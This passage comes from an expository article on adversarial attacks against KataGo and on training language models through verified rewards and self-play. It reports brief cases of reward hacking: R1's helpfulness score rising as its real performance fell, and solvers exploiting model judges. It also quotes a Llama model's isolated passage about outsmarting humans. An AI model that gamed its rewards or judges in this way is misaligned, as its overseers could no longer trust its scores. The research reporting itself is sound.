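The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the top row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In the arms race, KataGo also learned to beat every earlier adversary in the series most of the time. But it was learning to handle only particular loops. Changing the size of the loop or the shape of the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender, brought the error back.

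In the gift attack, which doesn't involve loops, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. That rule hardly ever changes the best move in an ordinary game, so this looks like another coverage failure. More search fixes this error more easily than the cyclic one.

The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. Another flaw in the transformer program, which learned purely from self-play, supports this. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program had the same weakness in a joseki, a standard corner sequence, that KataGo's developers had previously fixed with hand-made positions.

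Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though. The improved versions of KataGo had trained on many cyclic positions and still failed on new ones, while a person can usually grasp the idea from a few examples.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Its tests used 720 games against the original adversary, all from openings that already contained a loop. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of these games and the mixed network in 24%. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. The mixed network seems to judge loops better, but nobody had retrained the adversary to attack it. Tseng's transformer program also lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary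 beat it 78% of the time.

In the March 2026 interview, Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now evaluated the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but that the underlying research problem was "still unsolved". There are too many possible combinations for hand-made examples to cover, because the groups in a fight may have different numbers of liberties and different sizes of eye, and sometimes three or four groups fight at once. KataGo moved to transformer networks in the summer of 2026. It is not yet known whether they can withstand a retrained adversary.

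### Brittle skill or rare gaps?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, bases the claim in its title on these attacks. It asks whether KataGo has "one or two bugs" that more training could remove, or so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. The later experiments fit the second description better. Most of the reliable attacks are variants of the cyclic one, but there are a great many variants, and fixing some has not fixed the rest.

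Despite these weaknesses, it is still fair to call KataGo superhuman on positions that arise when both sides are trying to play well. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weaknesses. Even Shin Jinseo, one of the strongest living players, had a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo 2–1, in a match Lantz mentions in *go lives*.

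Cyclic groups are rare in self-play and in professional games, but an opponent who knows about them can produce one in almost every game. A human professional who lost this way would probably adapt after a game or two, but KataGo's weights stay fixed while it plays, so the same trick keeps working. The gaps hardly matter to someone using KataGo to review a normal game, though they would matter a great deal if something valuable depended on KataGo beating an opponent who was free to look for them.

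### Training against a league

Training against more varied opponents could expose such errors. A single opponent may not be enough, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that always plays rock can beat its current self by switching to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program makes no overall progress. If each new version instead has to do well against all the earlier ones together, the pool gradually approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, and no strategy has an advantage over that mix.

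AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, used a league based on this idea. The league kept old versions as opponents and gave the main players more games against those they found hardest to beat. It also included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in other players even if their own strategies were poor in general. The main players then trained against the exploiters, so the training data included weaknesses that ordinary self-play might never have reached.

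This takes a lot of computation, because every exploiter needs training too. The arms race that Tseng and colleagues ran was like a small league with a single line of exploiters, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The researchers also used 18% of KataGo's training games for play against a weak, unusual opponent instead of ordinary play, and accepted that KataGo's normal strength might suffer. Even then, all nine adversaries in the series used cyclic attacks. A league for Go would need exploiters that differ much more from one another, or it would keep using computation to rediscover the same weakness.

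## Language models trained on their own checked answers

In Go, the rules provide unlimited positions and determine who won. Language models can be trained in a similar way when people supply problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a verifier compares the final answers with the answer key. Training makes the accepted solutions more likely, and the improved model tries again. The solutions are synthetic data, and some newer systems also write the problems.

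### From STaR to reinforcement learning

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early version of this loop. They had thousands of questions with answers but almost no examples of written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, which is expensive to collect. They took ten worked examples from earlier research, edited the reasoning slightly and put them before each new question. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, then wrote its own reasoning and answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer and trained GPT-J on it. The improved model wrote the data for the next round, but each round of training started again from the original GPT-J to limit overfitting.

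This loop stalls when the model can't solve any of the remaining problems, because a problem it fails to solve adds nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the right answer and asking for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the provided answer from the prompt so that the training example looked like an unaided solution.

The trained model answered 72.5% of the everyday questions correctly, about the same as a model 30 times its size. GPT-J trained on the answers alone scored 12.5 percentage points lower, while people score 89%. In a second test, the model had to add two numbers of up to five digits. It started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit numbers, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of all the sums right. However, the filter checks only the answer, so with five options per question, bad reasoning will sometimes pass by luck.

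*Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a simplified version of the loop, ReST-EM, which alternates between two steps. In the "generate" step, a fixed copy of the model samples many solutions. In the "improve" step, the model trains on the solutions that earned a reward. Standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest version of the model, so generation and training have to run together. Separating them makes ReST-EM easier to use with large models.

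The filter in STaR is already close to reinforcement learning. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average change in the weights is roughly

E[r · ∇ log p(y)]

Here y is a sampled solution, ∇ log p(y) is the change to the model that would make y more likely, and E is the average over the model's samples. If r were 1 for every solution, the average would be zero, as in the earlier result on training with unfiltered samples. The answer key removes some of the terms, so the average can be nonzero.

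### How GRPO learns from wrong answers

STaR throws wrong solutions away. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to train language models to reason, also uses them. One popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of solutions to the same problem and gives solution i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

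| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Rare successes and rare failures both get large advantages. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified version of GRPO and found that learning is fastest when the model solves a problem half the time. By their formula, learning is then about 12 times as fast as when the model solves a problem 5% of the time.

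Older methods train a second network to predict the reward from a partly written solution. This is difficult when the solution is long, because the model may later abandon what it has written. GRPO doesn't need a second network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It also limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities, and usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

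### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The researchers started from a base model with 671 billion weights and gave it no example solutions to imitate, because they thought human ways of reasoning might limit what it tried. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. That is slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

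DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 maths questions, along with programming tasks, science questions and logic puzzles. A program compared each maths answer with the correct one, and tests checked the code. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they had no good way to check them. Training also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between special markers, but did not score the reasoning itself.

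They also avoided using a neural network as the judge, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This happened when they trained a later model, R1, with a network that scored helpfulness. R1's helpfulness score kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell.

R1-Zero's main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MATH is a larger collection of competition problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty.

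| Test | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| MATH, level 4 | about 78% | 95% |
| MATH, level 5 (hardest) | about 55% | 90% |

These scores were close to the best available in January 2025, when OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. By late 2026, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on AIME, and the exam was too easy to show which was better.

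The solutions also got much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and the model more often went back over its work or tried a different approach. Nobody had shown it how to do this during the reinforcement learning. Its reasoning also became hard to read in places.

It is less clear how much of this R1-Zero discovered for itself. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of maths and code. Guo and colleagues found that the web pages in this text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero could have learned some of its reasoning from them. To test this, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1, the first of the new reasoning models. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Its score of 18.1% on AIME 2025 is stronger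 evidence, because those problems did not exist when the model was released. A model can therefore develop longer reasoning without copying examples from a reasoning model.

The loop needs a capable model to start with. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their solutions got longer, these models tended to repeat themselves. Qwen2-Math-7B was as small as the 7-billion-weight model but specialised in maths, so size alone probably doesn't explain the failures.

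### What takes the place of search

The two training loops have similar parts, but the language-model versions are mostly cruder.

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Model pretrained on human text |
| Source of problems | Its own games | Questions collected by people |
| Finding something better than the usual output | 1,600 simulations per move | 16 sampled solutions per question |
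| Judge | Rules of Go | Answer keys and program tests |
| Baseline for comparison | A trained value estimate | The group's average reward |
| What training adjusts towards | Search probabilities for every move | One advantage for the whole solution |

Sampling gives the model several solutions to choose from, much as tree search gives AlphaGo Zero several moves. But tree search uses what it finds along one path to decide where to look next, while the 16 solutions are sampled independently. If none of them is right, the model has no correct solution to learn from.

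DeepSeek also tried tree search. They had the model break its solutions into steps, searched over possible steps with the help of a value network, and trained both the model and the value network on the results. There are far more ways to continue a piece of text than moves in Go, so they had to limit how many continuations the search could try at each step, and it got stuck on mediocre solutions. They found it very hard to train a value network that could judge half-finished reasoning, and without a good one the model did not keep improving. Search did help when they used it only to answer questions, with a value network trained in advance.

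A long chain of thought makes up for some of this, because the model can notice a mistake and go back within a single solution. Independent samples can't build on each other. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

### When a model can judge its own answers

Without an answer key, a model can sometimes check its own answers. Suppose that 40% of its answers are right, and that it approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 57% of the approved answers are right, and training on them should improve the model. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) calls the increase in average answer quality from this filtering the generation–verification gap.

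In the experiments, the gap, measured relative to the room for improvement, tended to grow with the computation used in pretraining. There was little or no gap for factual questions. A model that doesn't know the year of a battle usually can't recognise the right year either. Even where there was a gap, repeating the loop stopped helping after a few rounds.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang et al., 2024) explains such gains as "sharpening". A model may give its best answer only some of the time, even though it could identify that answer by generating many candidates and scoring them. Training on the highest-scoring answers teaches it to give its best answer on the first try. This moves the extra computation from answering to training, as in AlphaGo Zero.

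But sharpening only helps if the answers the model scores highest are good. If a model gives the right year for a battle 30% of the time and the same wrong year the other 70%, choosing its most likely answer will produce the wrong year every time.

### When the verifier is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes, and a program can pass every test and still have a bug. Rad and colleagues asked how much error the training can tolerate. Their answer depends on one number:

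J = TPR − FPR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0, these rates are the average rewards for right and wrong answers. GRPO makes answers that score above their group's average more likely. If J, which is TPR minus FPR, is positive, right answers earn more on average and become more common. If J is zero, the verifier gives no useful guidance, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse.

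They tested this by training a model with 3 billion weights on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They treated the program test results as correct, then reversed some at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| J | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
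| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The model still learned something when the verifier rejected most of the right answers, but it lost nearly all of its ability when the verifier accepted slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

The paper's title refers to a bolder prediction, that errors change the rate of learning but not its fate. As long as J is positive, a model trained with a poor verifier should eventually become as accurate as one trained with a perfect verifier. The experiment does not establish this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models' scores were still quite different.

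The errors in the experiment were also random, but real ones often aren't. If a set of tests doesn't include an empty list, it will accept programs that crash only on that input. Those programs get the same reward as correct ones, so training doesn't discourage them. Averaging J over many problems can hide such errors, so a positive J is less reassuring than the theory suggests.

A majority vote can serve as a verifier, though it makes errors. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) had a model answer each question many times and rewarded the solutions that matched its most common answer. This more than doubled a small maths model's score on AIME 2024 without an answer key. Voting can work because right answers agree, while wrong ones tend to differ from each other. For example, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when the most common answer from 16 attempts was used.

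The vote is a perfect verifier, as measured by J, when the most common answer to a question is right. When that answer is wrong, the vote rejects every right answer and J is negative. The method therefore depends on the most common answer being right often enough, and on improvement on those questions carrying over to the rest. It can also fail because a model that gave the same answer to every question would always agree with itself and receive the full reward. Rad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained by majority vote or on their own confidence ended up producing only a narrow set of outputs.

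### New ability, or the same ability more often?

R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems. Training may have taught it new ways to reason, or only made good reasoning more frequent. Researchers have tried to find out which by giving the base model many more attempts.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

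pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.02), a single attempt nearly always fails. But over 256 independent attempts (k = 256), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. A model that seems unable to solve a problem may therefore be able to solve it occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with trained versions in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. A hypothetical case with two problems shows how this could happen. If a base model solves each problem 2% of the time, and the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other, then training raises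 average pass@1 (the chance of success in one attempt) from 2% to 45%, but lowers average pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) from 99% to 50%.

They also followed one model with 7 billion weights through 450 steps of GRPO on a set of maths problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
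|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, nearly all the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came after that. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a check of only two problems, the base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them itself.

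Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what this training can achieve, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training had no such limit. A language model has so many possible outputs that it needs pretraining to produce any right answers at all, but pretraining also keeps it close to the kinds of solution it can already produce. They also found that a small model DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k.

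Some of their own results are less clear-cut. They tried six training algorithms, and on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, all six trained models scored higher than the base model at k = 256, but by at most 1.2 points, which is close to a tie. The damage seems to come from training for longer on the same problems.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. A program that picked random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a 64% chance of guessing the answer to an AIME problem within 1,024 tries. To account for this, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that were easiest to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model solved six of these that they could classify, and five of the six had at least one solution with correct reasoning.

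They may have read the solutions generously, though. One of the two base-model solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the final answer is right.

In a reply presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that counts a solution only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They used another language model to check the reasoning because there were far too many solutions to read. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at large k. If the checking model was reliable, this suggests that many of the base model's late successes were guesses. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a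 full set of tests by luck.

In a second reply, *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weak, and pass@k fell on some maths tests where it was already strong. This fits much of what Yue and colleagues saw, since they mostly tested models on maths and code, which their pretraining had covered heavily.

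*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stay clearly ahead of their base models as k increases. But its tests stop at k = 16, before most of the crossovers Yue's group found, so they do little to resolve the disagreement.

The theory in *Rate or Fate?* supports the pessimists. If a model never produces a right answer to a problem, rewards can't make one more likely. When several approaches are right, training concentrates on whichever was most common at the start, which could explain why rarer ones disappear. However, the theory treats each problem separately. A real network uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns from one can help with another it has never solved. Nvidia's results are hard to explain without this transfer.

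The right measure depends on how the model is used. Someone asking a chatbot a question gets one answer and may have no way to check it, so raising the success rate from 2% to 90% helps a lot. A mathematician with a proof checker can run thousands of attempts and needs only one to work, so a model that no longer tries rare approaches may be worse for this purpose than the original.

The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear as problems get longer, because a model that can sometimes do each step may still have almost no chance of solving the whole problem. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time, it will complete the whole solution about six times in a million. Even with 256 attempts, it has only a 0.15% chance of succeeding at least once. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%,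 the model will solve the long problem on its first attempt 35% of the time.

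## Models that write the problems as well as the answers

A model trained with GRPO on checked answers learns nothing more from a problem once it gets the answer right every time, so someone has to find a harder one. AlphaGo Zero didn't run out of challenging games, because its opponent improved whenever it did. Several research groups have tried to give language models a similar supply of increasingly hard problems by having a proposer write them and a solver answer them. Both start from the same base model, and in some systems they share one set of weights.

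In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a more speculative reason: if models ever surpass people, they may have little left to learn from tasks written by people.

### Why middling problems earn the most

The solver earns a reward for a right answer, as before. The proposer's reward is harder to design. Paying it for every problem the solver gets right would produce questions like 1 + 1, and paying it for every failure would produce questions nobody can answer. Designers therefore base the reward on p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out the formulas of several systems side by side, including Absolute Zero and two later ones, R-Zero and SPICE:

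- Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail
- R-Zero: 1 − 2·|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions
- SPICE: exp(−(p(1 − p) − ¼)² / 0.02)

If the solver makes eight attempts, a problem earns the proposer the following, leaving out R-Zero's penalty:

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
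| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

R-Zero has no answer key, so it counts an answer as a success if it matches the most common answer, and at least one always does.

R-Zero and SPICE give the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right half the time, which is also where GRPO learns fastest. In Absolute Zero, the proposer does best with harder problems, which the solver gets right about one time in four. With eight attempts per problem, the reward is highest when exactly one succeeds, but a very hard problem usually produces no successes and so gets no reward. The expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where p is now the solver's true success rate, and it peaks when p is about 26%.

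None of the formulas measures whether a model learns anything from a problem. A problem that is hard because it is long-winded or ambiguous scores as high as one that is hard because it needs a new idea.

### Python as the judge

Absolute Zero works with small computer programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. Suppose the program adds up the squares of a number's digits and the input is 4,729. The output is 16 + 49 + 4 + 81 = 150. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

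- Deduction: given the program and 4,729, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and 150, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given inputs and outputs, write the program.

The proposer doesn't need to be able to solve its own problems, because Python can quickly run a program forwards even when working backwards from the output is difficult. Running the program also filters out proposals that crash. To encourage variety, the prompt includes some of the proposer's earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

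Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen models with 7 billion weights, one general and one specialised in code. Their average maths scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points respectively, although the training included no maths problems. Models that other researchers had trained on human-collected programming problems gained only 0.65 points in maths. Larger code models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest had levelled off.

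The "zero" in the name refers only to the training problems. The Qwen models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, so they did not have to learn programming or arithmetic from scratch in the loop.

A program can also check answers that the problem-writer couldn't work out in words. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 418 puzzle generators, each with its own checking program. One generator produces a grid of numbers and asks for the path across it with the lowest total, which a few lines of code can find exactly. Training on these puzzles raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights by 14% on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 4% for training on answers that Claude wrote without code. This isn't self-play, because a stronger model wrote the puzzles and did not change during training, but it shows how much the checking matters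 when the same model writes the problems.

### Votes, documents and human examples

Most questions don't come with a program that can check their answers. R-Zero, built by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, lets the proposer write any maths question and, like TTRL, treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

As the proposer writes harder questions, the majority answer is right less often. Huang's group found that the majority answer matched GPT-4o's on 79% of questions in the first round but only 63% in the third. The proposer's reward makes this worse because it is highest when only half the answers agree.

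*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 20,000 passages collected from the web. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage, so the proposer has information that the solver doesn't, even though the two roles share weights. Taking answers from the text makes them less likely to be wrong, but the proposer can still misread a passage.

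Training ran for 640 rounds with 128 passages in each, so the average passage came up about four times. To test whether both roles were improving, Liu and colleagues froze a copy of the model at round 200. The frozen solver got 55% of the questions right at first, but only 35% of those written by later versions of the proposer. On questions from the frozen proposer, later versions of the solver improved from 55% to 85%. Freezing the proposer during training slowed the solver's progress. SPICE also beat a version in which a fixed model with 32 billion weights wrote the questions, so a proposer that adapts can be more useful than a stronger one that stays fixed.

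R-Few, built by Yu and colleagues at Tencent, adds human examples to R-Zero. It uses either 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web (about 2,300 or 11,600). Each prompt to the proposer includes zero to five of these questions. The solver trains on human and generated questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer trains for five steps, then the solver for ten, and the cycle repeats ten times. The solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrives, then recovers.

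### How the four systems compare

Yu and colleagues report results for all four systems on the same two base models. The scores are averages over nine tests of maths and general reasoning:

| System | Source of the answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
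| R-Few, 1% | Vote and human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | Vote and human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner (no self-play) | All 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The systems with outside information do best. With the smaller model, all of them do worse than ordinary training on the full set of human questions. With the larger model, R-Few does slightly better than ordinary training while using a twentieth of the data.

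The order within the top group is less certain. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has a similar table with SPICE results from a different research group, in which SPICE averages 50.2 and 53.9. On one maths contest, the larger model scores 60.9 in that table and 70.0 in Yu's, so gaps of a point or two between methods mean little.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. R-Zero raised the smaller model's score on grade-school arithmetic problems from 72.6 to 90.6, and this test accounts for nearly a third of its average gain. The larger model started at 90.9 and gained only 1.5 points. A base model often fails to follow instructions or to state its final answer in the required form, and almost any reinforcement learning will fix these problems. For this reason, He and colleagues started from an instruction-trained model.

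The systems also differ in how long they keep improving. R-Zero peaks within a few rounds and then declines. R-Few plateaus later and at a higher score. Liu and colleagues report steady progress through all 640 rounds of SPICE, the longest run of the three, though it too drew on only 20,000 passages.

### Repetition, padding and wrong labels

When Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero, its questions quickly became repetitive. A measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later rose again, but only because the proposer had learned to pad its questions, making them far longer, and longer text contains more different word pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, mostly because of their length. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and kept their variety.

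Absolute Zero's proposer fails differently, in that it often writes programs that return their input unchanged, f(x) = x. These problems aren't worth solving, even though running the code guarantees that the answers are right.

DiagEvo, a system by Wei and colleagues, tries to improve both the questions and the labels. A separate model compares the solver's failed attempts with answers that agree with the majority and lists the mistakes it finds. The proposer then writes new questions aimed at the most frequent mistakes. DiagEvo also discards questions on which the vote is close. If eight answers split 4–3–1, changing one can remove the majority, so the label is little better than chance. DiagEvo averages 53.5 and 57.4 on the two Qwen models. However, its filter can't catch a mistake that the solver makes consistently, and it relies on a model outside the loop to diagnose errors.

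### Is there anything left to learn?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that these failures have a common cause. The loop keeps producing data, but the amount that the solver can learn from the data doesn't keep growing. They estimate this amount with a measure from Finzi and colleagues called epiplexity:

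S = Σ (log 1/Pᵢ − log 1/P_final)

The sum runs over the training tokens. Pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to a token when that token first appeared in training, and P_final is the probability the fully trained model assigns to it. S is therefore the total surprise that training removed. As with the cellular automata, data scores low if it is too simple, like a long list of f(x) = x problems, or effectively random.

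They tested this on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. Induction tasks contained by far the most to learn. Better proposers also wrote richer problems, and a recent model with 4 billion weights beat an older one with 14 billion. But when the same model kept training through self-play, S swung up and down from round to round instead of rising. The solver got worse, and the proposer's problems collapsed into a few patterns.

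These experiments were small, and they don't show that the swings caused the decline. S counts everything a model can learn from the data, useful or not, so it could rise while test scores fell. The paper recommends keeping the proposer and verifier up to date with the solver, enlarging the model as its data gets richer, and letting it look for outside information. Nobody has yet shown that a system with all three would avoid the plateau.

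Lack of variety is a problem even before training starts. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several recent models to write 1,000 tasks each without examples, then estimated how many clearly different kinds of task each set contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had the equivalent of 12, and GPT-5.5's had 11. A collection of only 175 human examples had 20. When the prompts drew on the whole human collection, the estimate rose to 29, so a small amount of human data can widen the range of problems well beyond that of the examples.

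The same paper reports a plateau in a related loop, in which a model labels problems itself and reuses them. The average maths score of a 7-billion-weight model rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds either added almost nothing or lowered the score.

Creative writing and other open-ended tasks usually need another model as the judge. Yu and Mou's group tested nine judges on 150 cases designed to mislead them with length, formatting or a confident tone. Without guidance, the judges picked the better answer 36% to 54% of the time. A written list of criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%. In a self-play loop, training would reward the solver for exploiting the judge's remaining errors.

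Another concern is that a reward for correct output does not limit what the model writes while reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model with Absolute Zero, it occasionally wrote alarming passages, including one about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Such isolated passages are weak evidence about what a model would do.

### Olympiad problems and formal proofs

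Formal mathematics is the field most like Go. In Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, fixed rules determine what each step does and whether the proof is complete, so a wrong answer can't pass just because it is popular. But unlike a Go program, a theorem prover has no opponent to supply problems at its own level, so developers have had to find another source.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, made its theorems by working backwards. A program drew random geometric diagrams and deduced everything it could about them. For each fact, it traced which parts of the diagram the proof needed. Sometimes the proof used a point that wasn't in the statement of the fact. For example, the standard proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles adds the midpoint of the base and joins it to the opposite corner, which splits the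 triangle into two matching halves. Choosing such a point is the creative step in many geometry proofs, because there are endless options.

This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed an extra point. A language model was trained from scratch on this data, which included no human proofs. When the deduction program couldn't solve a new problem, the model suggested a point to add and the program tried again. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 14 for the deduction program alone and about 26 for the average gold medallist. AlphaGeometry did not adapt its training problems to the solver. Its random diagrams gave enough variety because the deduction program could label any number of them correctly.

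AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, applied AlphaZero's method to Lean. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but they were still useful for training because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. The system used tree search to find proofs, Lean checked them, and the network trained on the successes. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated huge numbers of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them until it could solve the original.

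At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours. AI has since moved beyond olympiad problems. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified a proof that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with the company's model, Claude.

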